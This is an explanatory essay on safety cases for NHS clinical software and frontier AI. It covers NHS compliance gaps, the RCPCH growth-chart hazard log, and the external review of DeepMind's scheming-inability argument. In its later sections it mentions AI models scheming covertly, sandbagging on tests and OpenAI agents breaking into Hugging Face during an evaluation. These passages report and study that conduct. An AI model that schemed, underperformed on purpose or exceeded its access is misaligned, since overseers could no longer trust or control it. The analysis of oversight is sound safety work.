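In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up, *Unfit for the future?*, in BMJ Innovations. They analysed the comments that organisations added to their replies, along with unpublished data on safety officers' hours. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, gives slightly higher totals for the original survey (211 replies and 14,848 products) but the same percentages.

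The researchers identified four causes that reinforce each other: poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, ineffective procedures for checking products, and the habit of adding the safety officer's role to someone's existing job. Comments in the first paper illustrate these problems. One organisation did not ask for the maker's safety case when buying software because it thought suppliers should provide it by default, and it did not record whether they had. Another started its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades.

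Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and integrated care boards had 0.4. The comments suggest that these figures are too high, because officers usually fit the work around other duties. In the first paper, trusts other than ambulance trusts averaged 107 deployments. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, these trusts have less than three days a year for each deployment, including updates, incidents and new purchases. About 76 of the 107 would have no safety case from either side. If each local safety case took ten days to write, clearing the backlog would occupy the officers full-time for more than two and a half years.

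Eleven organisations had given the role to a senior leader, such as the medical director's deputy or the chief nurse. The researchers see some value in this, because it gives safety an advocate among senior staff, but point out that these leaders have the least time for the role. Some were chief clinical information officers, who may have to judge the safety of projects they are promoting. TEWV's ban on conflicting targets is meant to prevent this.

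These explanations come from short written comments, and the researchers acknowledge that interviews would have given more context and let them ask for clarification. The comments show the reasons organisations gave, but not which change would raise compliance most. The data on hours come from 163 organisations.

### Old systems and the record of no harm

Much of the shortfall is in software that hospitals installed before they took the standards seriously. One organisation told Oskrochi and colleagues that it reviewed such "legacy" systems only after a serious incident or when somebody developed them further. In 2024 the council of safety officers that Jeeves chairs argued that clinical risk is "likely lower" in systems that have run without issue for many years.

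The council's argument has some merit. Years of heavy use will usually expose a fault that occurs often and has obvious effects, such as a prescribing screen that crashes every week. But QRISK2 gave some patients wrong scores for seven years without obvious trouble. The argument also depends on how many times staff used the system, how much of the harm they would have noticed, and whether updates have changed the system. Oskrochi and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a system installed since 2012 has gone without updates, and an update should prompt a review.

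NHS England's consultation on the standards offers several options for legacy systems. One would let organisations use a "proven in-use" justification to reduce or modify the requirements. This could leave more time for dangerous products, but only if organisations had to supply the information behind that justification. Otherwise, the option would officially approve the "safe anyway" reasoning behind the Nimrod safety case.

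### What the law requires

Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards a legal requirement and say the organisations are failing to meet it. NHS England often uses similar language. Its *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* states that compliance is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and its guidance for developers describes DCB0129 as "legally required".

The background document to the consultation is more precise. NHS England published both standards under section 250 of the 2012 Act, which originally required health and care bodies only to "have regard to" such standards. Parliament has since strengthened the section twice:

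| In force from | Amending law | Change to section 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2025 | Section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022 | "Have regard to" becomes "must comply" |
| 5 February 2026 | Section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | IT providers can also come under a duty to comply |

However, NHS England states that bodies must continue to "have regard to" the current standards, and that future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers. The new duty to comply therefore does not yet apply to the current standards.

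In English public law, a body with a duty to have regard to a standard must consider it properly and have a good reason to depart from it. A trust with many safety cases missing might still have met that duty if it had read DCB0160 and recorded why it was dealing with its riskiest products first, but not if it had never considered the standard. The survey counted documents and did not record organisations' reasons for departing from the standard, so it cannot show how many of the 5,982 deployments involved a breach. The organisations also replied before the first of the two changes took effect.

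In practice, purchasing could matter more than the courts. NHS England tells developers that adopters will check for compliance with DCB0129 before they use a product. But the surveyed organisations had no record of the maker's safety case for about 75% of deployments, which suggests that adopters don't always check. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, so a maker without a safety case can often still sell its product.

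### AI scribes and the review of the standards

In 2025 NHS England's chief clinical information officer issued a letter about AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technologies. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) describes the letter as a wake-up call about practitioners' responsibilities when using these tools, and says many clinicians had not known of their legal obligations. It cites a Health Service Journal article whose headline says NHS England ordered trusts to halt "safety risk" AI projects. Grimes and Oskrochi both do consultancy work, and Grimes also owns shares in Tortus AI, whose scribe Asgari and colleagues were testing, so he has interests on both sides of this question.

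Under the standards, the GP practices in the earlier example would have to obtain the scribe maker's DCB0129 safety case and then write their own under DCB0160. Only their own safety case could show how often their doctors fail to notice that the scribe has left out an allergy. Grimes and Oskrochi point out that GP practices and other community services often lack the IT departments and oversight that hospitals have. Neither paper from the survey covers general practice or social care, so nobody knows how many practices with a scribe have done this work.

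NHS England lists AI and ambient voice technologies among the newer tools whose risks the current standards "do not adequately address". Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and identified AI governance as a critical gap. They also wanted better monitoring after a product goes into use, which is especially important for AI because models can drift or change without notice.

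The groups considered the current means of enforcing the standards insufficient. The follow-up paper proposes that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health and care providers, should regulate compliance. The first paper also proposes a central database of makers' safety case reports, preferably public.

The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England. Its 41 questions include whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements, an idea the focus groups widely supported. Tiered requirements would help a trust with 107 deployments and little more than one safety officer, provided each product's tier depended on how the trust used it. A general-purpose language model may be low-risk when drafting meeting minutes but high-risk when summarising a patient's allergies.

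AI is less prominent in the questionnaire than in the reasons NHS England gives for the review. The only question specifically about AI is in an optional section and asks whether the implementation guidance should cover it. NHS England expects changes to the standards themselves to come mainly from a different section. If NHS England handles AI only in guidance, makers and hospitals could have a legal duty to follow the general requirements, but only advice on matters such as changes to a model.

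The optional section also includes a question on how far to inform or involve patients and the public. NHS England plans to publish a report on the replies and its proposed approach to revising the standards, but has given no date. It expects that some new guidance and templates could come quickly and other changes will take longer.

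## Published safety cases and what outside readers found

Oskrochi and colleagues counted the NHS's safety cases but did not read them. Few outsiders could have, because safety cases are rarely published. The few that are public let us check what an outside reader can find in a safety case and what emerges only when someone uses the product.

### A growth chart with a public hazard log

The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) makes the Digital Growth Charts, conventional software with no AI. A hospital's record system sends a child's age, sex and measurements to the college's server, which returns a centile, the percentage of comparable children who measure less. Doctors and health visitors use centiles to spot a baby who isn't feeding enough or a child whose growth has slowed. RCPCH's *Digital growth charts* describes the software as a registered medical device that many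 NHS trusts already use.

The college publishes the program's code, its DCB0129 safety case report and its hazard log. RCPCH's *Digital Growth Charts Hazard Log* explains that each hazard has its own page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Anyone can read and comment on these pages, which keep the history of each hazard's ratings and the discussion behind them. The college may close a hazard but never deletes one. The college considers this safer than the usual NHS spreadsheet, where a typing mistake can delete a row.

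The RCPCH safety case report rates five hazards after the measures against them:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is unavailable | Minor | Low | 1 |
| A record system sends the wrong data | Minor | Low | 1 |
| A record system sends data in the wrong units | Minor | Low | 1 |
| The service returns incorrect centile data | Major | Very low | 2 |
| Another organisation runs its own copy of the code and makes a mistake | Minor | Medium | 2 |

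The "very low" likelihood rating for incorrect centile data rests mainly on one large test. Before release, the team ran data for about 4,000 synthetic children through the new software and found that the results matched those of earlier centile programs to four decimal places. Tim Cole, the statistician who originated the method behind the charts, supervised the work, and the team checked some results by hand. The college concluded that it needed no further measures against this hazard.

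A reader who knows nothing about growth can still question the ratings. Four of the five hazards end with a doctor seeing a wrong centile, but only the one caused by the college's own server is rated major. Some of the difference may be justified, because a mistyped weight affects one point on a chart, where it will probably stand out, while a server fault could affect every point. But a badly installed copy of the code could affect every point too. If the college rated that hazard as major, its score on the NHS matrix would rise from 2 to 3, "undesirable".

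The college's expert Project Board justified the lower rating partly on the grounds that its members, in long careers, had not seen severe harm caused solely by faulty growth chart data. Their experience deserves some weight, but it is also evidence based on the absence of observed harm, and doctors may never trace a late diagnosis back to a misplaced point on a chart.

### A question from Wales

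The team added the hazard about wrong units, with a note of thanks, because John Meredith of Digital Health and Care Wales had asked the college for clarification. A record system might send a weight in grams when the server expects kilograms, or a height in metres instead of centimetres. The server rejects values far out of range, so a height of 1.15 produces a message that the height should be in centimetres.

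Because the hazard log is public, every other hospital and software supplier can now see the problem Meredith raised and check its own system for it. If the log had been private, Meredith could still have asked the same question, and a conscientious maker would still have recorded the hazard.

### Two investigations in July 2026

RCPCH's *Safety Investigations* lists two investigations that the college opened on 23 July 2026. Both concern charts at Kent Community Health NHS Foundation Trust (KCHFT), whose staff view them through a patient record system called RiO.

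RCPCH's *Pooled Term Data Discrepancy Report* (2026) deals with babies born at term, roughly between 37 and 42 weeks of pregnancy. British parents and clinicians have long used paper charts that compare a term baby's birth weight with those of all term babies pooled together. RCPCH's *Clinical Safety of the dGC Project* records that the Project Board abolished the averaged term reference for the digital version, so the software compares each baby with others of exactly the same gestation. KCHFT wanted its screens to match its paper charts, so it sent the server a gestation of exactly 40 weeks for every term baby.

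That setting did not reproduce the paper charts at birth, because babies born at 40 weeks differ from the average of all term babies. The investigation calculated the centiles under each method for three real babies. Rounded figures for two of them appear here.

| Measurement | Paper chart | KCHFT's setting | Exact gestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl born at 37 weeks and 2 days: birth weight, 2.79 kg | 11 | 6 | 42 |
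| Her weight at 11 days, 2.76 kg | none | 1 | 14 |
| Her weight at 32 days, 3.55 kg | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Boy born at 41 weeks and 5 days: birth weight, 4.14 kg | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| His head circumference at birth, 37.0 cm | 93 | 96 | 88 |

The girl looks small for her age or nearly average, depending on the column. Under KCHFT's setting, she seems to fall from the 6th centile to the 1st in eleven days, although she weighed only about 1% less than at birth. The paper chart omits centile curves for the first two weeks so that staff will look at the percentage change in weight instead. KCHFT's setting tends to make the boy look bigger than he should, because it compares him with less mature babies.

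All the arithmetic in the table is correct. The paper chart compares a baby with term babies in general, and the digital chart compares her with equally mature ones. Either comparison could be useful to a doctor who knows which one the chart makes. KCHFT's setting doesn't make either comparison properly at birth.

RCPCH's *Trisomy 21 Reference Mismatch Report* (2026) concerns a girl of almost nine months who weighed 7.34 kg. Children with trisomy 21, or Down's syndrome, have their own growth charts because they tend to be smaller. The screen showed the Down's syndrome curves for girls, with her weight close to the middle line, but the pop-up label beside the point gave the result for girls in general, the 19th centile, instead of the correct 49th. When the customer looked again later, the label showed the 49th.

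The college reproduced both numbers exactly, so it knows what went wrong but not which component caused it. The record system, the software connecting it to the server, or the chart component could have kept an old result after somebody switched charts. That would explain why the label corrected itself, but nobody has recorded the fault as it happened. The college knew of no bad clinical decision that resulted from the fault.

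### Why 4,000 test children could not reveal the problem

To produce a centile, the program first finds the right row in a reference table for the child's sex and age. The row contains a median M, a measure of spread S, and a number L that corrects for skewness, since more children are far above the median weight than far below it. For a measurement x, the program then calculates

z = [(x/M)ᴸ − 1] / (L × S)

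The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between the child's measurement and the median, and it is converted to a centile using the normal distribution. For the girl with Down's syndrome, z was −0.862 (the 19th centile) on the general reference and −0.016 (the 49th) on the Down's syndrome reference.

Comparing the new software with older programs is a demanding test of this formula, but it can't show whether the programs look up the right row for the child, because two programs that use the same wrong row will still agree. The programs' results differed by around one ten-thousandth of a centile point, and the error on the girl's chart was about 300,000 times larger. Since the programs agreed about the 4,000 synthetic children, either they all used the same rule for term babies or the test did not include cases where different rules would change the result.

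Adding more synthetic children would not have helped. By the rule of three, 4,000 results without a material disagreement put the rate of calculation faults below about 1 in 1,300, provided that the synthetic children resemble real ones. Four million would lower that limit a thousandfold, but would still not limit the chance that a trust's record system describes every term baby as a 40-week baby, because that happens outside the software under test. In formal safety-argument terms, the claim about correct centiles needed a side-claim that the reference was the one the clinician expected, which the published argument did not include.

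The college's safety case also relies on clinicians to notice a point that is out of line with a child's earlier measurements. This is a reasonable safeguard against a mistyped weight, but a wrong reference can move all the points together, so that none stands out.

Comparing programs that follow different rules reveals more. *Comparison of electronic growth chart software reveals clinically relevant variability* (Perchard, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested ten growth chart packages by giving made-up patients to centres across the UK that used them. For a baby with a low birth weight at 37 weeks, only 6 of 12 results matched the college's software. Only half corrected for gestation in babies born between 36 and 42 weeks. The researchers presented these results eight months before the college opened its investigation.

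The study used the college's software as the "gold standard" and defined accuracy as agreement with it, so a package that faithfully reproduced the paper chart for term babies would have scored as inaccurate. The study shows that the packages disagree, but it does not establish which of them uses the most suitable reference.

### What is still open

The college's growth charts committee has three options for term babies. It can keep the exact-gestation method and train users to expect results that differ from those on paper, return to the pooled reference, or display both results under separate names. In the meantime, the report advises KCHFT not to change its setting, because switching would abruptly change some babies' centiles. The software treats a missing gestation as 40 weeks, so asking trusts to leave that field blank would not restore the paper method.

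The college has done more about the Down's syndrome chart. According to RCPCH's *Post-Market Surveillance (PMS)*, its software now labels each result with the reference and the exact version of the code that produced it, and the chart can handle a mismatch between the two sources. The hazard remains open, and the college states that the new controls do not by themselves justify a lower risk rating. This is a better standard than many hazard logs apply.

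The labels should also help if somebody finds another serious defect. The server does not store results, so the college cannot look up which children a fault affected. Each trust has to keep the labels and search its own records, but results from before version 5.0.0 may have no labels.

The surveillance page summarises the platform's safety record to date. It describes the Down's syndrome mismatch and says the college has otherwise had no reports of "methodological or mathematical error" in the calculations, but it does not mention the term babies. The college could defend the omission, since its investigation classified those discrepancies as differences between methods. But hospital staff who read only the summary would not learn that one baby's birth weight could appear on the 6th, 11th or 42nd centile.

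Marcus Baw, a GP, writes and approves much of this material. He is the clinical safety officer, one of the two lead developers, and the owner of the surveillance process. A safety officer who wrote the code will know its weak points better than a visiting clinician would, but he is also judging his own work. Several colleagues review the safety case report, though they include the other lead developer and the product's managers. TEWV, the mental health trust discussed earlier, bars its safety officer from having conflicting targets for a similar reason.

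The open log gives outsiders a chance to disagree with him, and the college compares this with the peer review of academic papers. It adds that the charts "do not rely on external validation", which is sensible, because no outsider has a duty to check them. One hazard in the log came from an outsider's question. A customer noticed the Down's syndrome mismatch on a screen, and nothing in either investigation suggests that anyone found the problem by reading the safety case. Publication clearly let outsiders follow the correction, including the parts the college has not finished.

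### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Readers of the growth chart documents have had little to say about the argument itself. An AI safety case received much closer attention. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published an argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it as it applied to the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument has two premises:

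1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. This form of argument is attractive because the developer has to show only that the model lacks one ability and doesn't have to prove that its aims are good, which nobody knows how to do. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with tests on stand-in tasks. The reviewers praised the safety case for stating its argument and some of its weaknesses more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model, and for making its tests available to others.

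Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months. They came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise they worked from public documents.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Together they then checked its logic, drew a model of the system, worked out how the system could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the safety case's conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a mindset they took from Leveson to counter confirmation bias.

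### What the public text left out

From the published material, the reviewers could not establish:

- whether DeepMind had relied on the argument to approve the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or had published it as research;
- how bad a harm had to be to count as severe;
- whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it;
- whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or across Google, with about 185,000 employees;
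- who would check the model's work, and how quickly they could intervene;
- whether DeepMind had a hazard log, a target for acceptable risk or an estimate of the risk that remained.

The outside readers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found no measurable sign that DeepMind could use to tell when the argument had expired. The argument was supposed to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. During those months, the company would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but could also make it better at scheming.

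### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The reviewers' most important objection is to the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to succeed. The reviewers found no worked examples or data supporting this argument and called it an intuitive analogy.

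They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one change passed through ordinary controls into a system with wide reach, without anyone needing to hide anything.

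Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe by their definition. Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paper is mostly about deliberate scheming. The paper's diagram includes the claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which a severe accident would contradict. In the text, DeepMind often limits the claim to severe harm through scheming, and the accidents are weaker evidence against that version. They still suggest that a scheming model might need to get only one bad change past its reviewers, which could take luck rather than exceptional stealth.

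A better counterexample appears only in the review's appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, deliberately hid huge unauthorised positions from his managers while working under the bank's normal oversight. DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at concealment, but then it would have to say how much stealth counts as "top human-level" and show that its tests measure that amount.

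On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests were moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use, where it might have different tools and more context. The tests also could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The growth charts had a similar gap between test and use, because both developers tested a component carefully and then drew a conclusion about a larger system.

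Some of the criticism depends on the standard the reviewers chose. They judged the argument as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether it did. They also assessed it against Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. A missing side-claim is a weakness in any format, but it is hardly fair to blame an author for breaking the rules of a notation they never set out to follow. The gaps in the definitions of the system, its setting and the harm would matter under any standard. The reviewers wrote that the shortcomings reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind.

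Taken together, the reviewers' first individual readings had already raised many of the doubts that the team later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them. Two members also tried to weigh the evidence with numerical measures like Good's. The exercise helped them think, but they did not find its outputs directly useful because the probabilities were too subjective.

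The reviewers recommend that developers publish the decision a safety case supports, the exact system and setting it covers, its weakest parts, and the changes that would invalidate it. If a developer has to withhold material for security or commercial reasons, it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. They also want the company, not individual employees, to be the named author, since the company takes responsibility for the release and people find it hard to criticise colleagues by name. Reviewer and developer should then exchange several rounds of questions and answers. In such an exchange, the reviewers could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing descriptions instead of spending months reconstructing them.

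### Publishing the structure without the evidence

Other companies have published less. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries, released its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The framework begins with the claim that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supports this with claims that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and divides those claims into smaller ones.

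An outsider can check such a framework for omissions, and a competitor can borrow it. For example, a road safety group could check whether any claim covers a lorry that breaks down in a construction zone. But the framework does not contain the test results or fault rates needed to tell whether the claim holds for a particular lorry on a particular road. Similarly, a hospital that published only the structure of the safety case for its X-ray tool could state that a radiologist rereads every low-ranked scan within a day, but a patient would need the audit figures to know whether this happens.

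DeepMind's case shows that structure and test results may not be enough. It included both, but the reviewers' biggest difficulty was not knowing what system the results were meant to describe or where people would use it. The college published its structure, its code and a summary of its tests, but did not explain how each trust had connected the software to its records. Under the NHS standards, that information belongs in the trust's own safety case.

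### What AI developers publish now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that come close to safety cases. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, sets out an argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, followed by a list of the argument's limitations. One claim, similar to DeepMind's, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two others are that any known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone undetected. These two claims give the argument further support if a model turns out to be stealthier than its tests suggested.

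Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways things could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues' own sketch of a safety case needed a similar claim, and so did DeepMind's argument. Stating the claim explicitly gives critics something specific to dispute.

The public version is redacted. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts it at 186 pages and notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar lapse and says Anthropic disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps.

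Anthropic also removed one incident from the public text. It had asked Claude to review the report, and according to TNW, Claude's assessment was that the incident was important and could be published in some form. A model's comments on the risks of models like itself are no substitute for an independent reader's. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to demand an outside audit of the report but had not done so when TNW published its article.

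Some outsiders have seen more than the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports since 2025. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received drafts with and without the redactions. For a later one, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on private evidence, so that readers know which ones they cannot check.

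These reviews have gone through more than one round, something DeepMind's reviewers would have liked to have. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, then the revised version Anthropic sent on 3 March. It expected the public text to change accordingly. METR (2026) also expected changes to the public text after it reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report.

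In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that the terms of this access let Anthropic veto their review of the August report or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and used only the company's internal version of the report, without separate access to its evidence. They expect future reviews to have different terms. The team that reviewed DeepMind's argument did not need DeepMind's permission to publish, but could see only the published argument.

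OpenAI has mostly published its procedures. In May 2026 it released a governance framework that explains how its safety practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). On 28 September it went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

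This partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on release. Reinforcement learning happens well before release, and mistakes there can cause harm on their own, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. But developers usually begin reinforcement learning after choosing the model's design and most of its training data, so a safety case that started there would still miss some early decisions that Feakins and colleagues want covered.

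According to Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines include a written dissent by someone from another team, who looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The dissent is a sensible way to collect the "defeaters" that Assurance 2.0 calls for, although an employee may find it harder to press an objection than an outsider would.

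According to Bu, the promise to inform the public covers the findings of investigations into serious incidents and the improvements that follow. Those findings appear after something has gone wrong, whereas a safety case is supposed to be open to challenge beforehand. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. These posts describe how OpenAI intends to write and review its safety cases, but outsiders would need to read an actual safety case to do for OpenAI what six part-time reviewers did for DeepMind.

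## What publication could add to public debate, and what it could cost

People can recommend safety cases without wanting the public to read them. Buhl and colleagues propose them for self-regulation by AI companies and for regulation by governments, and either could work with documents that only the company and its regulator see. The University of York's *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK* recommends AI safety cases as a way to build public trust. It was written to advise policymakers before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. But a patient who can't read a safety case knows only that it exists, which is little better than knowing that nobody has reported any harm.

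York also expects safety cases to increase public acceptance of AI, which would be bad if the tool in question is dangerous. Publication improves debate if it makes people more willing to accept safe tools and less willing to accept dangerous ones. It might help by letting outsiders dispute specific assumptions, find errors, reuse each other's work, and check later events against what the author promised.

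### Disputing a claim and holding its author to it

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025 as an independent advisory body, found that trust is closely linked to transparency and to people's ability to understand and challenge decisions made with AI. It is hard to challenge a general assurance that an AI scribe is safe because doctors check every note. But if the GP practices in the earlier example published their assumption that doctors miss no more than 10% of the allergies the scribe leaves out, a GP elsewhere could challenge that figure with an audit.

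Oskrochi and colleagues include Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, in their list of harmful software failures. More than 700 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted on the basis of its figures. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was robust, while Fujitsu, which supplied it, kept a log of known errors. If that log had been public, a subpostmaster accused of theft could have done more than say the computer must be wrong. Her lawyer could have asked whether a particular fault had affected her branch on a particular day. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, but that safeguard failed, and a public log would have provided a second one.

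There is less evidence that outsiders find errors. A question from Wales led to one new hazard in the public log for the children's growth charts, and six reviewers found serious gaps in DeepMind's argument about scheming. In both cases, the readers had unusual expertise or a professional reason to look.

Publication also puts the author's promises on record. Suppose the GP practices publish their limit of one serious harm a year from omitted allergies, and a later audit finds that doctors miss 25% of the scribe's omissions. Anyone who put that rate into the published calculation would get 1.5 serious harms a year. The practices would then have to improve the checking, stop using the scribe or defend a higher limit in public.

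They could also quietly change the limit to two. A public change log, with the date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason, would expose that. Under a similar rule in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish their safety frameworks and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

### A public database of makers' reports

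Oskrochi and colleagues call for a central database, "preferably public", of all makers' DCB0129 safety case reports. The database would be useful even before anyone read the reports, because buyers could see at once whether a product had one. Buyers don't always check now, but checking would take minutes if makers had to deposit a report before selling to the NHS.

A database would also expose copying, because software could find the same paragraphs in 40 reports, which takes no medical expertise. Each entry would need a version number and a date so that a hospital doesn't rely on a report about software it no longer runs.

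For hospitals' own DCB0160 safety cases, Oskrochi and colleagues ask for ways to share assessments between trusts and to warn other safety officers quickly about local incidents. They estimate that about 11,500 deployments lack the hospital's own safety case. If each took ten days to write, and seeing another trust's work saved three of those days, sharing would save about 34,500 days, or nearly 160 years of one full-time officer's work.

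At a roundtable on AI in the NHS, one participant complained that AI tools for general practice have to satisfy different frameworks at each integrated care board and each practice (Clark, Kim and Macaskill, 2026, *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS?*). The National Commission has proposed a scheme that might help, in which care providers would share their approaches and risk controls and in return get access to a repository of other providers' practice, according to HTN's health technology news report *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

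Sharing can spread mistakes too. If the first hospital to assess the X-ray tool overlooks an image archive that drops patient numbers, ten hospitals that copy its hazard log will overlook the same hazard in their own archives. Each hospital could avoid this by listing hazards itself before reading anyone else's list. That would use up some of the time saved by sharing, but comparing the lists might reveal hazards the first hospital missed.

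The proposal's bigger weakness is that it would make only the makers' reports public. A trust's settings for the growth charts, or how well local doctors check a scribe's notes, belong in the local safety case, which patients could not read in such a database. Publishing every local safety case in full may be too much to ask of trusts with little more than one safety officer. They could still publish a page for each high-risk product with its local settings, main assumptions and latest audit.

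### Incidents without arguments

The National Commission has recommended a different kind of public record, one that would let people search for safety information about specific AI medical devices, including adverse incidents (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The model is MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine.

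A search of incident reports would not show why the maker thought the product was safe. Linking the reports to a database of safety cases would let a reader compare the limit the maker promised with the harm reported. The comparison would have the usual weaknesses of incident reports, but a maker that promised no more than one serious harm a year would still need to explain five confirmed cases.

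The search would leave out some of the tools patients are most likely to encounter. HTN notes that MHRA does not regulate scribes as medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity's summary of its evidence to the commission, asks who regulates tools that affect patients' safety but are not classed as devices. DCB0129 covers many of these tools, so a database of makers' reports would fill part of this gap.

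The commission also found that the makers of many AI products declare them to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, and that this limits understanding of their risks. Publication might add most for these products, because normally no independent body has reviewed them before sale.

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) states that a cross-government response to the recommendations will follow, and until then they are advice.

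### Would authors be less honest?

A safety officer who expects a journalist to read the hazard log may describe a danger more mildly or leave it out. The hospital team that told its board its processes were unsafe might not have written that in a published document. Even Oskrochi and colleagues, who favour openness, withheld their combined dataset to protect organisations' reputations.

Lawyers may also advise caution. Oskrochi and colleagues expect that an injured patient could use a missing safety case as evidence that the hospital was reckless. A published safety case could also help the patient's lawyer if it recorded a doubt and the hospital went ahead anyway. But keeping the document private gives limited protection, so a careful author already has to allow for a hostile reader. In an English civil claim, each side normally has to disclose documents that damage its own case, and anyone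 can ask an NHS body for its records under freedom of information law, though exemptions apply.

Publishing makers' reports poses much less risk to candour than publishing hospitals' own safety cases. Makers already write for potential customers, and a maker that wants to play down a danger has reason to do so whether or not patients can read the report.

One remedy is to let an independent reviewer read both the public and internal versions and report whether the public one is a fair account, as METR has done for parts of Anthropic's risk reports. This works only if the reviewer can publish an unfavourable finding without the company's approval. California's SB 53 instead prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million.

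Neither remedy helps with doubts that nobody wrote down, and some of the hospital staff left things out even when writing for colleagues. Regulators could make it easier to record doubts by treating open hazards as normal. A log of 40 hazards with none still open should worry a reader more than one with three open hazards and a plan for each.

### Trade secrets and security

Most of what a reader needs to know is not a trade secret. A rival who learns that a scribe omits 3% of new allergies learns almost nothing about how to build one. The maker may not want its scribe compared with a product that omits 1%, but allowing that comparison is a reason to publish the figure.

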